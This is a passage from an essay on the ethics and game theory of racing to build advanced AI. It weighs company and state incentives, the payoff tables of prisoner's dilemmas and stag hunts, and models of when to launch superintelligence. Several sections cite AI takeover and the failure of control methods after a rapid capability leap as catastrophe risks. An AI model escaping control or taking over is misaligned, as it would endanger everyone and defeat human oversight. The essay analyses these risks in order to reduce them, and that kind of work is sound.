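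Glover resists the excuse by checking whether it is true. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work that his replacement might never have considered. Accepting would lend the research some of his good name, while refusing on principle makes it slightly less respectable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and does as little as he can without being sacked. Such constant pretence is hard to confine to one part of a life, and it may end in self-disgust.

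Each of these effects has a counterpart in AI. People who leave a frontier company can work on safety somewhere else, and sometimes others listen to them because they left. Alberto writes that concern about AI safety went mainstream after Jacob Coxon posted on Twitter and resigned from Anthropic. But Coxon's example also supports working at a frontier company, because he had to work at Anthropic before he could resign from it.

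Small acts can also set off what Glover calls spirals. When a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, so the first sales do damage far out of proportion to their size. Competition over AI could spiral in a similar way. One more serious competitor convinces the others that they have less time, so they raise more money and hire more people, and their spending attracts further competitors. Glover warns that the start and speed of a spiral are very hard to predict, so a company cannot show that its contribution to a race is harmless merely by pointing out that it is small.

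Glover's best-known example concerns harm that many people do together. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total. Similarly, if 12 companies each shorten the time left for safety research by a month, none of them can dismiss its month as nothing, because together they have used up a year.

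Sharing out the harm makes sense only if each contribution adds something. Glover contrasts the beans with an election, in which one more vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. Safety research is like the beans, because every month of it helps a little. A determined rival's launch date could be more like the election. If the rival would launch on the same day whatever the careful company did, staying out would not delay the danger.

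Glover and Williams disagree about complicity. Glover discusses a principle that some people live by, which he takes from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that the lie may come into the world but not through me. He objects that when someone keeps to this principle, other people usually suffer for it. He also thinks that people find it attractive because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. A chemist who cannot bring himself to work on weapons may have an admirable character and still be making the wrong choice. Williams thinks it matters in itself which part of the harm is a person's own doing. If a careful company's system caused a catastrophe that a rival's system would otherwise have caused a month later, Williams could still hold the company responsible in a special way, while Glover would ask what difference the company had made.

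### When every company thinks it is the safest

Williams thought the example George set would hardly matter, because George's position was not public enough. The head of a frontier developer does hold a public position, and Anthropic's strategy depends on others following its example. They can follow its decision to compete as easily as its safety practices. Glover saw a similar problem with his own conclusion, and ended his paper by saying that in some cases where the no-difference argument is sound, people should not advertise the fact.

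In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses "benevolent preemption" to mean a developer's attempt to reach AGI first because it believes its rivals are less safe. This may do some good if only one developer believes it and is right, but it becomes a problem when every developer believes the same of its rivals.

Suppose that two companies, A and B, care only about preventing a catastrophe. Each believes that its own system would carry a 10% risk if launched now and a 6% risk after another year of safety work, while the other's would carry a 30% risk now and an 18% risk in a year. If only one company hurries, it will certainly launch first. Otherwise, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows the risk of catastrophe as A sees it.

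| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 12% | 30% |
| A hurries | 10% | 20% |

A expects less risk if it hurries, whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. So both hurry and each expects a 20% risk, although each would have expected only 12% if both had waited. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither is selfish and both want the same thing. They disagree only about who is safer. If they agreed that both systems carried a 20% risk now and a 12% risk in a year, neither would have any reason to hurry.

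Tan calls the extra motive to hurry a "saviour premium". It equals the harm a catastrophe would do, multiplied by how much more likely the company thinks it is than its rival to build AGI safely. The premium grows with that harm, so the people most frightened of AI can have the strongest motive to build it quickly.

Tan gives three examples. Amodei has argued that being at the frontier gives Anthropic leverage over the industry's safety standards. Musk founded xAI to correct what he saw as faults in the AI that OpenAI and Google were building. Altman has presented US-led AGI as the only protection against an authoritarian version. The examples are not equally good. Altman's argument is at least as much about who would hold power as about whose system would be safer, and Amodei has since denied that a race to the top means getting there first. But Amodei also says that a company has more influence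 when it leads, so a company that wants as much influence as possible still has a reason to get ahead. Its rivals can't easily tell whether it is hurrying to gain influence or to win the race.

At most one company can be the safest, so if five companies each claim to be, at least four are wrong. Outsiders therefore learn very little from the claim. The companies that choose to compete are also likely to include those that overrate themselves. If five groups are considering starting a company, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it would do more good than harm, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. Nick Bostrom and colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse, because when any one group can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

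Financial interests make it even harder for a developer to judge its own safety honestly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for care, his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic would therefore profit from overestimating its own safety, as would any other company in its position, though this does not show that Amodei is insincere. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Amodei partly agrees, saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, a line that Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

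### Whether a careful company has to lead

Mowshowitz accepts Amodei's description of the tension but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to raise safety standards, and pulls other companies into both. That might be worthwhile if the standards rose high enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own are still "woefully inadequate". He says Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If they can't, the most careful company is only slightly safer than the others. In the first example above, if the careful company's risk were 18% instead of 10%, joining would stop helping once the hurry added more than two thirds of a percentage point to the risk, leaving aside any effect on its rivals.

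He also asks why Anthropic has to be in front, given that Amodei admits a company can race to the top from second place. In the same invented model, suppose that the careful company, as leader, has an even chance of being first and persuades its rivals to cut their risk by four points, but the hurry it causes adds six points to the total. Overall risk falls from 20% to 19%. In second place, the company has only a one in five chance of being first and its rivals cut their risk by three points, but the hurry it causes adds just two. Overall risk falls to 17.6%. On these figures, the company does more good in second place, even though it has less influence there.

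The best reply is that only a leader can slow the frontier down. If the leader pauses, the most capable systems stop improving until somebody catches up, whereas they go on improving if a company in second place pauses. If the leader in the example held back and cut the amount that hurry adds from six points to two, the total would fall to 15%, the best result of the three. Second place may also be hard to keep, because a company that deliberately fell behind could lose the customers who pay for its research and for the advanced models that its safety researchers study. The argument can work even if the top is not high enough, as long as it is higher than it would have been without Anthropic by enough to make up for the hurry.

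This reply works only if the leader actually gives up some of its lead. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and the training run it put off in November may be a recent example. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would discover this or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did.

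He suggests asking people whether they would support an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it. Their answers would separate those who compete only because others will from those who would want to build AI in any case. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone stopped. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks that without a race the benefits would not justify the present risks. He works at Anthropic and supports strong, coordinated limits on what all developers may build.

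## The case that restraint serves each rival's own interest

An American president who cared only about Americans and a Chinese leader who cared only about China could both have good reason not to race. The claim is that racing endangers the side that does it, even if that side wins. This argument does not depend on how much foreigners' lives count or which side would rule more kindly. It directly challenges governments that cite their own security as a reason not to slow down.

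### The dangers of winning

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They grant its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect loss of control, war and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

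A system able to defeat every rival's army could also destroy the state that built it. Such a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid leap in capability, because rivals would have time to catch up or interfere if AI improved gradually. The leap would also make losing control more likely, since control methods that worked before it might fail afterward and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman conclude at one point that the chance of losing control would be "high", but their argument shows only that it would be higher than with slower progress, and they say elsewhere that they take no position on how likely it is.

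A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before anyone built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if the rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far ahead the leader was, or thought it could still win. In the first case, the rival would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. In the second, the leader would have to hide its progress, which is hard to do with huge data centres. In the third, the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a nuclear power would go to war over data centres, partly because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a government that dismissed it would also have no reason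 to race for it.

Even a country that won the race, avoided war and kept control of its AI could face a coup by the few people in charge of the system, whether in a company or a security agency. A system that could overpower other countries could also overpower the winner's own legislature, courts and army, and a hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to demand safeguards. American citizens and members of Congress therefore have a strong reason to oppose a race, though a leader who expects to be in charge of the system has a much weaker one. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, but they too could lose power to whoever ran the system.

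A government that doesn't believe superintelligence would bring domination can reject this argument, but it then has much less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish racing to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying ahead in technology generally, which they think a country can pursue without such a race.

### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change three of its four payoffs, one at a time. The table shows each side's payoffs at every step. The last column, which they do not calculate, shows how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice.

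| Step in the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| The prize is doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough (a tie at 100%) |
| Cooperation offers more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than one third |

The first change lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Three are already familiar: an AI takeover, domination by whoever controls AGI, and a war to stop a rival from reaching it. The other two are more gradual. Rapid changes could disrupt one part of society after another until society collapsed, or competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, each time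 by choice, until they could no longer take them back.

Learning how to make AI do what its developers intended would remove only the danger of an AI takeover. To use invented numbers, if the five dangers were independent and each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23%. If racing raised each to 8%, that chance would rise to 34%, and it would still be 28% if a takeover were ruled out completely. The dangers are not fully independent, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that evidence against an AI takeover could make deliberate misuse more likely, since a would-be dictator has more use for AI that obeys.

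They give two reasons why a race would raise the risks. One is that many of the remedies are social and slow. Legislatures need time to debate laws, and the United States and China would need time to negotiate terms that keep the loser of a race from going to war. The other is that safety researchers would have less time to study the most advanced models, which supporters of racing say their work depends on. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. This argument is weaker if the models do much of the safety research themselves and also work twice as fast, but a developer in a race would be tempted to use them to build the next model instead.

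The second change reflects their doubts that a lead in AI would bring domination. The third raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because besides avoiding a race, rivals that held back could develop safety techniques together, agree on tests for dangerous capabilities and find ways to stop terrorists from misusing AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that carefully designed threats might also help keep both sides from racing, but are unsure whether these would be too dangerous.

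The third change turns the game into a stag hunt, and it is the hardest to justify. Its size depends on how much rivals would cooperate, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely the necessary cooperation is. If mutual restraint were worth only 3.5, a side would need to be two thirds confident that its rival would hold back, instead of one third. At 3.1, it would need to be 91% confident. Someone who expected only a shallow agreement could therefore accept every warning about the dangers of a race and still want to be nearly certain of the rival's restraint before holding back.

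### How much trust is enough

The confidence a side needs depends on how costly each of two mistakes would be. It could hold back while its rival raced, or race while its rival would have held back. The cost of the first mistake is the value of a mutual race minus the value of restraint alone. The cost of the second is the value of mutual restraint minus the value of racing alone. Restraint is the better choice when

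*chance that the rival holds back > cost of first mistake ÷ (cost of first mistake + cost of second mistake)*

If the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else in the original dilemma changes, the two losses are 2 and 1, so the threshold is again two thirds. In the last row of the table they are 1 and 2, so the threshold is one third. A government with no idea whether its rival would hold back, and which therefore put the chance at 50%, would race in the first case and hold back in the second.

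Small changes in the payoffs can move the threshold substantially. In the two-thirds case, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favour of restraint lowers the threshold to one half. It rises to three quarters if a mutual race is worth 3 instead of 2, or if restraint alone is worth −1 instead of 0. If mutual restraint is worth only 4, or racing alone is worth 5, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

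Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a rival that sees more than a one-ninth chance that the other will also show restraint. They say that this threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but that is true only if the payoff from racing alone does not grow as well. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the gap would be the same, but the threshold would be one half.

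The same paper also gives an example in which restraint does not serve a state's own interest. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad whether China keeps control or not. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, despite the 10% risk of human extinction. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would do the same. The example is much less favourable to restraint than the table because it treats Chinese domination as no better than extinction and assumes that the United States can probably build superintelligence safely.

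With any of these payoffs, racing is still the best reply to a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case, which they consider unrealistic. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments might need little more than proof that both were rational to keep an agreement, since neither would then have a reason to break it. But racing is also rational for a government that expects its rival to race, so each would also have to know what the other expected. Inspections could help by showing each side what the other was doing, even though they would not change the payoffs.

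Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

The case is weaker for companies than for states. A company that races while its rivals hold back can win customers even if AI never gives anyone military dominance, so doubts about dominance hardly reduce its reward. It also has several rivals to worry about. If each of five rivals independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five did so would be only 59%.

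### Whether talk of a race starts one

So far, this section has treated the chance that a rival holds back as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that each side can change it, because racing convinces a rival that it must race too. If they are right, restraint can serve a state's interest even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose China would have a 10% chance of holding back if the United States raced. Under the original payoffs, racing would then be worth 2.2 to the United States, and restraint would be worth more if it raised that chance above 73%. For the chance to rise that much, China would have to see that the United States was holding back, and respond.

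The Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race with China for superintelligence and lasting dominance a dangerous fiction, because it could start such a race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was close, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They wrote that the real race to AGI was between American companies.

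There is fairly good evidence that the story of an AI race with China has affected American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the story to 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. Fear that China would reach AGI first also helped shape the Biden administration's limits on chip exports. Officials may have had that fear without the industry's help, but lobbyists clearly found it useful.

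It is harder to show that American talk has changed what China does. The most direct evidence in Transformer comes from a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, soon after the White House published its AI Action Plan. The participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. That is how a self-fulfilling prophecy would work, but it is one person's account.

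Chinese companies have since become more openly ambitious. In June 2026 Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. In November *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) described leaders of Chinese laboratories talking openly about AI that improves itself, and said that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The change could be a response to American racing, but it could also have happened without any race talk, because AI had become far more capable and profitable, and several Chinese chief executives had already said they wanted to build AGI.

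Ó hÉigeartaigh's two claims are also in some tension. Americans had been talking about a race for about eight years when he found that China was not in one. If talk alone easily started races, China should have been racing by then. Perhaps the effect is slow, or Beijing pays more attention to what the United States does, such as restricting chip sales. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, Xi has concentrated on making China's AI industry self-sufficient, which is a natural response to those restrictions but not a race for superintelligence. American alarm was partly a response to the Chinese government's 2017 announcement that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

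Concern about AI safety has also persisted in China despite talk of a race. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, one specialist on Chinese AI policy called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, although the article did not call for a slowdown.

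Even if China held back, Americans might not believe it. Qian points out that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements. If she is right, China could slow its most advanced AI projects and still alarm Washington with its plans for robots and power stations.

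## What impartial morality asks of a competitor

Once a state is certain that its rival will race, self-interest gives it no reason to hold back, but impartial morality might. An impartial company would not put its shareholders' interests above other people's, and an impartial American president would care as much about a farmer in Kenya as about one in Iowa. Neither would race just to be ahead. But they could still race if they thought that many people would die while they waited, or that the whole world would be worse off if their rival won.

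### The common good principle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that nobody should develop superintelligence except to benefit everyone, guided by moral ideals that people broadly agree on. He calls this the common good principle, and one of his reasons for it is fairness. A project to build superintelligence endangers everyone on the planet, so everyone should at least get a share of the gains.

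The principle concerns who should benefit from AI, not how fast anyone should develop it, so a company could sincerely accept it and still race. To give the principle some practical effect, Bostrom suggested what he called a windfall clause, a company's promise to distribute evenly among all people any profits above some enormous figure, such as a trillion dollars a year. States could make a similar promise in case one country's economy came to exceed, say, 90% of world output.

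Bostrom thought such promises would cost companies almost nothing, because each company was so unlikely to reach the threshold. That is less true now that Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to take in $636 billion in 2030. He also saw a benefit in starting early, while nobody knew who would win, because a clear leader has less to gain from agreeing to share. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online discussion of the chapter, one reader expected everyone to support the principle until somebody gained an advantage.

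### Counting future generations

A catastrophe that killed everyone would end about eight billion lives and prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), argued that very advanced technology could support an immense number of happy people across the reachable part of the universe, so every year of delay in developing it is a huge loss. Yet he concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety, not speed, because whether humanity ever develops this technology matters far more than when.

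Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity would flourish for 100 million years if it survived, and that each year would be equally valuable. A ten-year delay would lose one ten-millionth of that value, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in ten million.

Even someone who reasons this way should not wait forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs those background dangers against the danger of launching superintelligence. Roughly, waiting is best as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than the delay adds. Suppose superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of extinction today, safety research reduces that risk by a twentieth each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. The best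 time to launch would be in about 30 years, when the risk from AI had fallen to about 2%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

These calculations count it as a loss if people who might have lived never exist. Many people disagree, since nobody suffers that loss. They may prefer a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who exist now matter. That view can still be impartial, because it can count all those people equally, but it makes delay much harder to justify.

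### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what a person-affecting view implies. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

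In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That figure comes from comparing launching today only with never launching, and it depends on superintelligence making lives extremely long. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

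The acceptable risk also falls if waiting would make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points. If safety research reduces the risk by a twentieth each year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 32%. By this formula, a developer facing a 10% risk should launch at once, although the same developer would wait about 30 years in the earlier example, which counted future generations.

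The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for judging a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. Using the actual rate in the formula lowers the threshold from about 32% to about 12%, at least for decisions about the next few years.

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Under these models, it is therefore often best to pause for a few months or years at that point, and sometimes best to hurry to develop AGI beforehand.

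The case for speed is stronger for people who are old, ill or poor, since they have less to lose and could gain a lot. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom points out that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. But they would benefit from an earlier launch only if the winner shared the technology with them. So a state that cites the world's poor as a reason to race should be willing to commit to something like the common good principle.

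The mathematician Olle Häggström classes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he describes in *Full speed ahead* as abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own conclusion is more limited. In a note at the start of the online version, he says that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's future, and that deciding what is best overall would require considering other important factors. The paper therefore does not withdraw his earlier argument for putting safety before speed.

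The disagreement matters even for a delay of six months, during which about 31 million people die. Suppose again that the delay would lower the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, saving about eight million existing people in expectation. If AI would eventually prevent more than about a quarter of all deaths, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented, counting only people alive today. Counting future generations would easily reverse the answer. But a company's delay causes these deaths only if it holds up the technology itself. If a rival launches an equally good system on the original date, patients get their cures and the world faces the rival's risks just as early.

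### When impartial rivals still race

Suppose two sides are developing superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 12% if one races and 20% if both race. A side that races against a careful rival is sure to win, and otherwise each side has an even chance. Both sides value a catastrophe at 0 and survival at 1, whoever wins.

Each side then cares only about whether the world survives. If B is careful, A gets 0.95 by being careful and 0.88 by racing. If B races, A gets 0.88 by being careful and 0.80 by racing. A does better by being careful in both cases, even though it is sure to lose if it is careful while B races.

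Now suppose that each side values survival at only 0.7 if the other wins. When both do the same thing, each has an even chance of winning, so survival is worth 0.85 on average. A's expected payoffs are:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 | 0.88 × 0.7 = 0.62 |
| A races | 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 |

A and B are now in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.68, although each would have got about 0.81 if both had been careful.

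The change happens well before the value of the other side's victory, *v*, falls to 0.7. If B races, A gets 0.88*v* by being careful and 0.80 × (1 + *v*)/2 by racing, so racing is better when *v* is below about 0.83. If B is careful, A gets 0.95 × (1 + *v*)/2 by being careful and 0.88 by racing, so racing is better when *v* is below about 0.85. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does when *v* is below 0.83, and by being careful whatever B does when *v* is above 0.85. Between those values, A does better by doing the opposite of B.

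Even a moderate dislike of its rival can lead a side to race. It need only think that the surviving world would be about a sixth worse if the rival won. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman include a similar dislike of the other side's victory in their own model of an AI race and call it enmity.

Whether impartiality would help depends on what the 0.7 represents. It might be how well the losing side would fare, with the winner getting 1. An impartial A would then count both sides' outcomes, which add up to 1.7 whoever wins, and would go back to being careful. But the 0.7 might instead be A's estimate of how good the *whole world* would be under B. In that case, A is already impartial and still races. Agent-neutral reasons can conflict as sharply as selfish ones. An American official may sincerely believe that everyone, including the Chinese, would be better off if the United States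 won, while a Chinese official sincerely believes the opposite.

If both sides agreed that the world would be worth 1 if A won and 0.7 if B won, the conflict would disappear. B would be careful whatever A did, A would race, and both would value the result at 0.88. To be impartial, B would then have to let A win, which is a lot to ask of a government.

Rivals who share the same aim can also end up in a race because they disagree about the facts. In Tan's example, two companies care only about preventing a catastrophe, but both hurry because each believes the other's system is three times as dangerous as its own. Agent-neutral aims therefore remove the conflict only if the parties also agree on the facts and on whose victory would be better.

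Concern for future generations can support either caution or racing, depending on how long one expects the winner's influence to last. Counting those generations does not by itself change *v*, because it multiplies every payoff by the same enormous number. A century of bad government is a tiny part of 100 million years, so someone who expected the rival's rule to be temporary would put *v* very close to 1 and be careful. Someone who expected permanent totalitarian control could put *v* at 0.7 or lower and race.

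A credible promise to share the gains could also raise *v*. In this example, raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 would make care the better choice again. *Superintelligence* similarly argues that people have less reason to fight over who builds the first system if everybody benefits equally from any project's success. Sharing money would do much less to raise *v* for a country that mainly feared losing its political freedom.

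When the sides agree about the facts and the outcomes, they need not be fully impartial to avoid the dilemma. Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, considers a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection 2, defecting alone 4 and cooperating alone 1. Both players would cooperate if each gave the other's payoff a little more than half the weight of their own.

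### Whiff and Poof

Even people who agree about everything can settle on the worse outcome. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) shows how with two characters, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other's choice. The world is worth 10 if both push their buttons, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
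| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

These numbers measure how good the world is, not the payoffs to Whiff or Poof, and both want the highest number. If Poof pushes, Whiff should push too, for 10 instead of 0. But if Poof does not push, Whiff should not push either, for 6 instead of 0. So if neither pushes, each has done the best he could, given what the other did. Neither has acted wrongly under act-utilitarianism, which requires each person to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances.

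It seems obvious that both should push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill would do so if each knew the other was rational and well-meaning too. Regan agrees that both should push but denies that act-utilitarianism requires this, since under that theory Whiff should match whatever Poof actually does. A rule that people in identical positions should do the same thing does not solve the problem either. In another of Regan's examples, the world is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, so one of them should stand aside. Two equally careful AI developers could be in that position if the world needed one such project but would be safer without a second.

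Two impartial governments would face Whiff and Poof's problem if the outcome were worth 10 when both were careful, 6 when both raced, and 0 when only one was careful. If each expected the other to race, both would race, even though neither was selfish and they agreed on the facts. With these numbers, a government should be careful only if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is more than 37.5%. The problem arises because it is worse for one side to be careful alone than for both to race. In the earlier example, when both sides value only survival, the problem does not arise because even one side's caution cuts the risk from 20% to 12%.

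Regan's solution, which he calls co-operative utilitarianism, has two steps. Each person should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results, then play their part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside it will do. If both Whiff and Poof are willing, both push. If Poof is not, Whiff does not push, and the world gets 6 instead of 0. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, also thinks that utilitarians need to recognise reasons that people have as a team, because altruists who follow only their individual reasons often achieve less.

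Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, denies that such cases show anything wrong with a theory. In one of Fullhart's examples, a dictatorship controls 100,000 people with electronic bracelets, which suddenly stop working. The people could overthrow the government if they all took off their bracelets at once, but if anyone failed to, those who did would face torture and execution. They have no time to talk. Together they ought to revolt, yet each of them ought to keep the bracelet on, because somebody is sure to lose their nerve. Fullhart sees no contradiction, because what a group should do and what one member should do are different questions, and only the answer to the second can guide someone deciding how to act.

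Regan and Fullhart would both advise against a useless sacrifice, but Regan also requires people to find out whether others will cooperate. The American and Chinese governments have time to ask, unlike the people with the bracelets. A government that assumed its rival would race and never checked would fail Regan's requirement even if it had guessed correctly.

### Holding back alone

Impartial morality can require a competitor to hold back even if its rival will not. In the worked example, a side that cares only about survival should be careful while the other races, because this lowers the risk from 20% to 12%, even though the careful side is then certain to lose.

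This holds only if the side's restraint reduces the risk enough to outweigh anything bad about the rival's victory. Suppose *v* is 0.9, so that A mildly prefers to win. If both race, A's payoff is 0.76. Holding back gives A a higher payoff only if it brings the risk below about 15.6%. If the risk stays at 20% because B goes just as fast without competition, A has given up an even chance of winning without making the world any safer, which would be a mistake for any *v* below 1.

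Restraint is also easier to waste when there are more than two competitors. Almeida describes a three-player dilemma in which Row and Column care equally about each other, while the third player, Side, is selfish and always defects. If Row and Column both cooperate, they get 3 each and Side gets 6. If they both defect, all three get 4, so Row and Column do worse by cooperating. They give Side's payoff no weight, but counting it would not justify their sacrifice, because the total is 12 either way. Cooperating only transfers some of the benefits to Side. Two careful AI companies would be in a similar position if they held back while a third took their customers and launched as early as it would have anyway.

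The leading developer has the best chance of doing some good by acting alone. Bostrom regards it as relatively attractive for a developer that reaches AGI first to pause for some or all of its lead and take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator to enforce it, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is very clear by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. But the leading companies are often only a few months apart, so the pause would probably be short. A company further behind can make a difference by slowing down mainly if the leader is hurrying because of it.

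A pause can also do harm. If a developer pauses too early and people decide the pause was pointless, they may be less willing to stop later, when a pause would help more. Work may move to less scrupulous developers. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance more suddenly once it ends. An impartial developer therefore has to consider what it would learn during a pause as well as how long the pause would last.

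Binder warns that giving safety research to rivals will not always reduce the risk, though it may look like a better option for a developer that would only waste its lead by waiting. Selfish actors who value their own survival will accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. For example, a state might be willing to launch at a 10% risk but currently face 20%. If a rival's research cuts the risk to 10%, the state may launch immediately instead of waiting. Whether the world ends up safer depends on how much risk the state would have accepted without the help.

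## Duties to one's own side, and limits on endangering others

Impartial morality can require a president to hold back even while a rival races. The president might answer that voters elect a president to look after them, not the world, and a company's directors could say the same about its shareholders. These duties are agent-relative, since each government has its own citizens to protect and each board its own shareholders. But ordinary morality also limits what people may do to outsiders, even out of loyalty. One limit is that they may not put others in grave danger without their consent.

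### What leaders owe their own side

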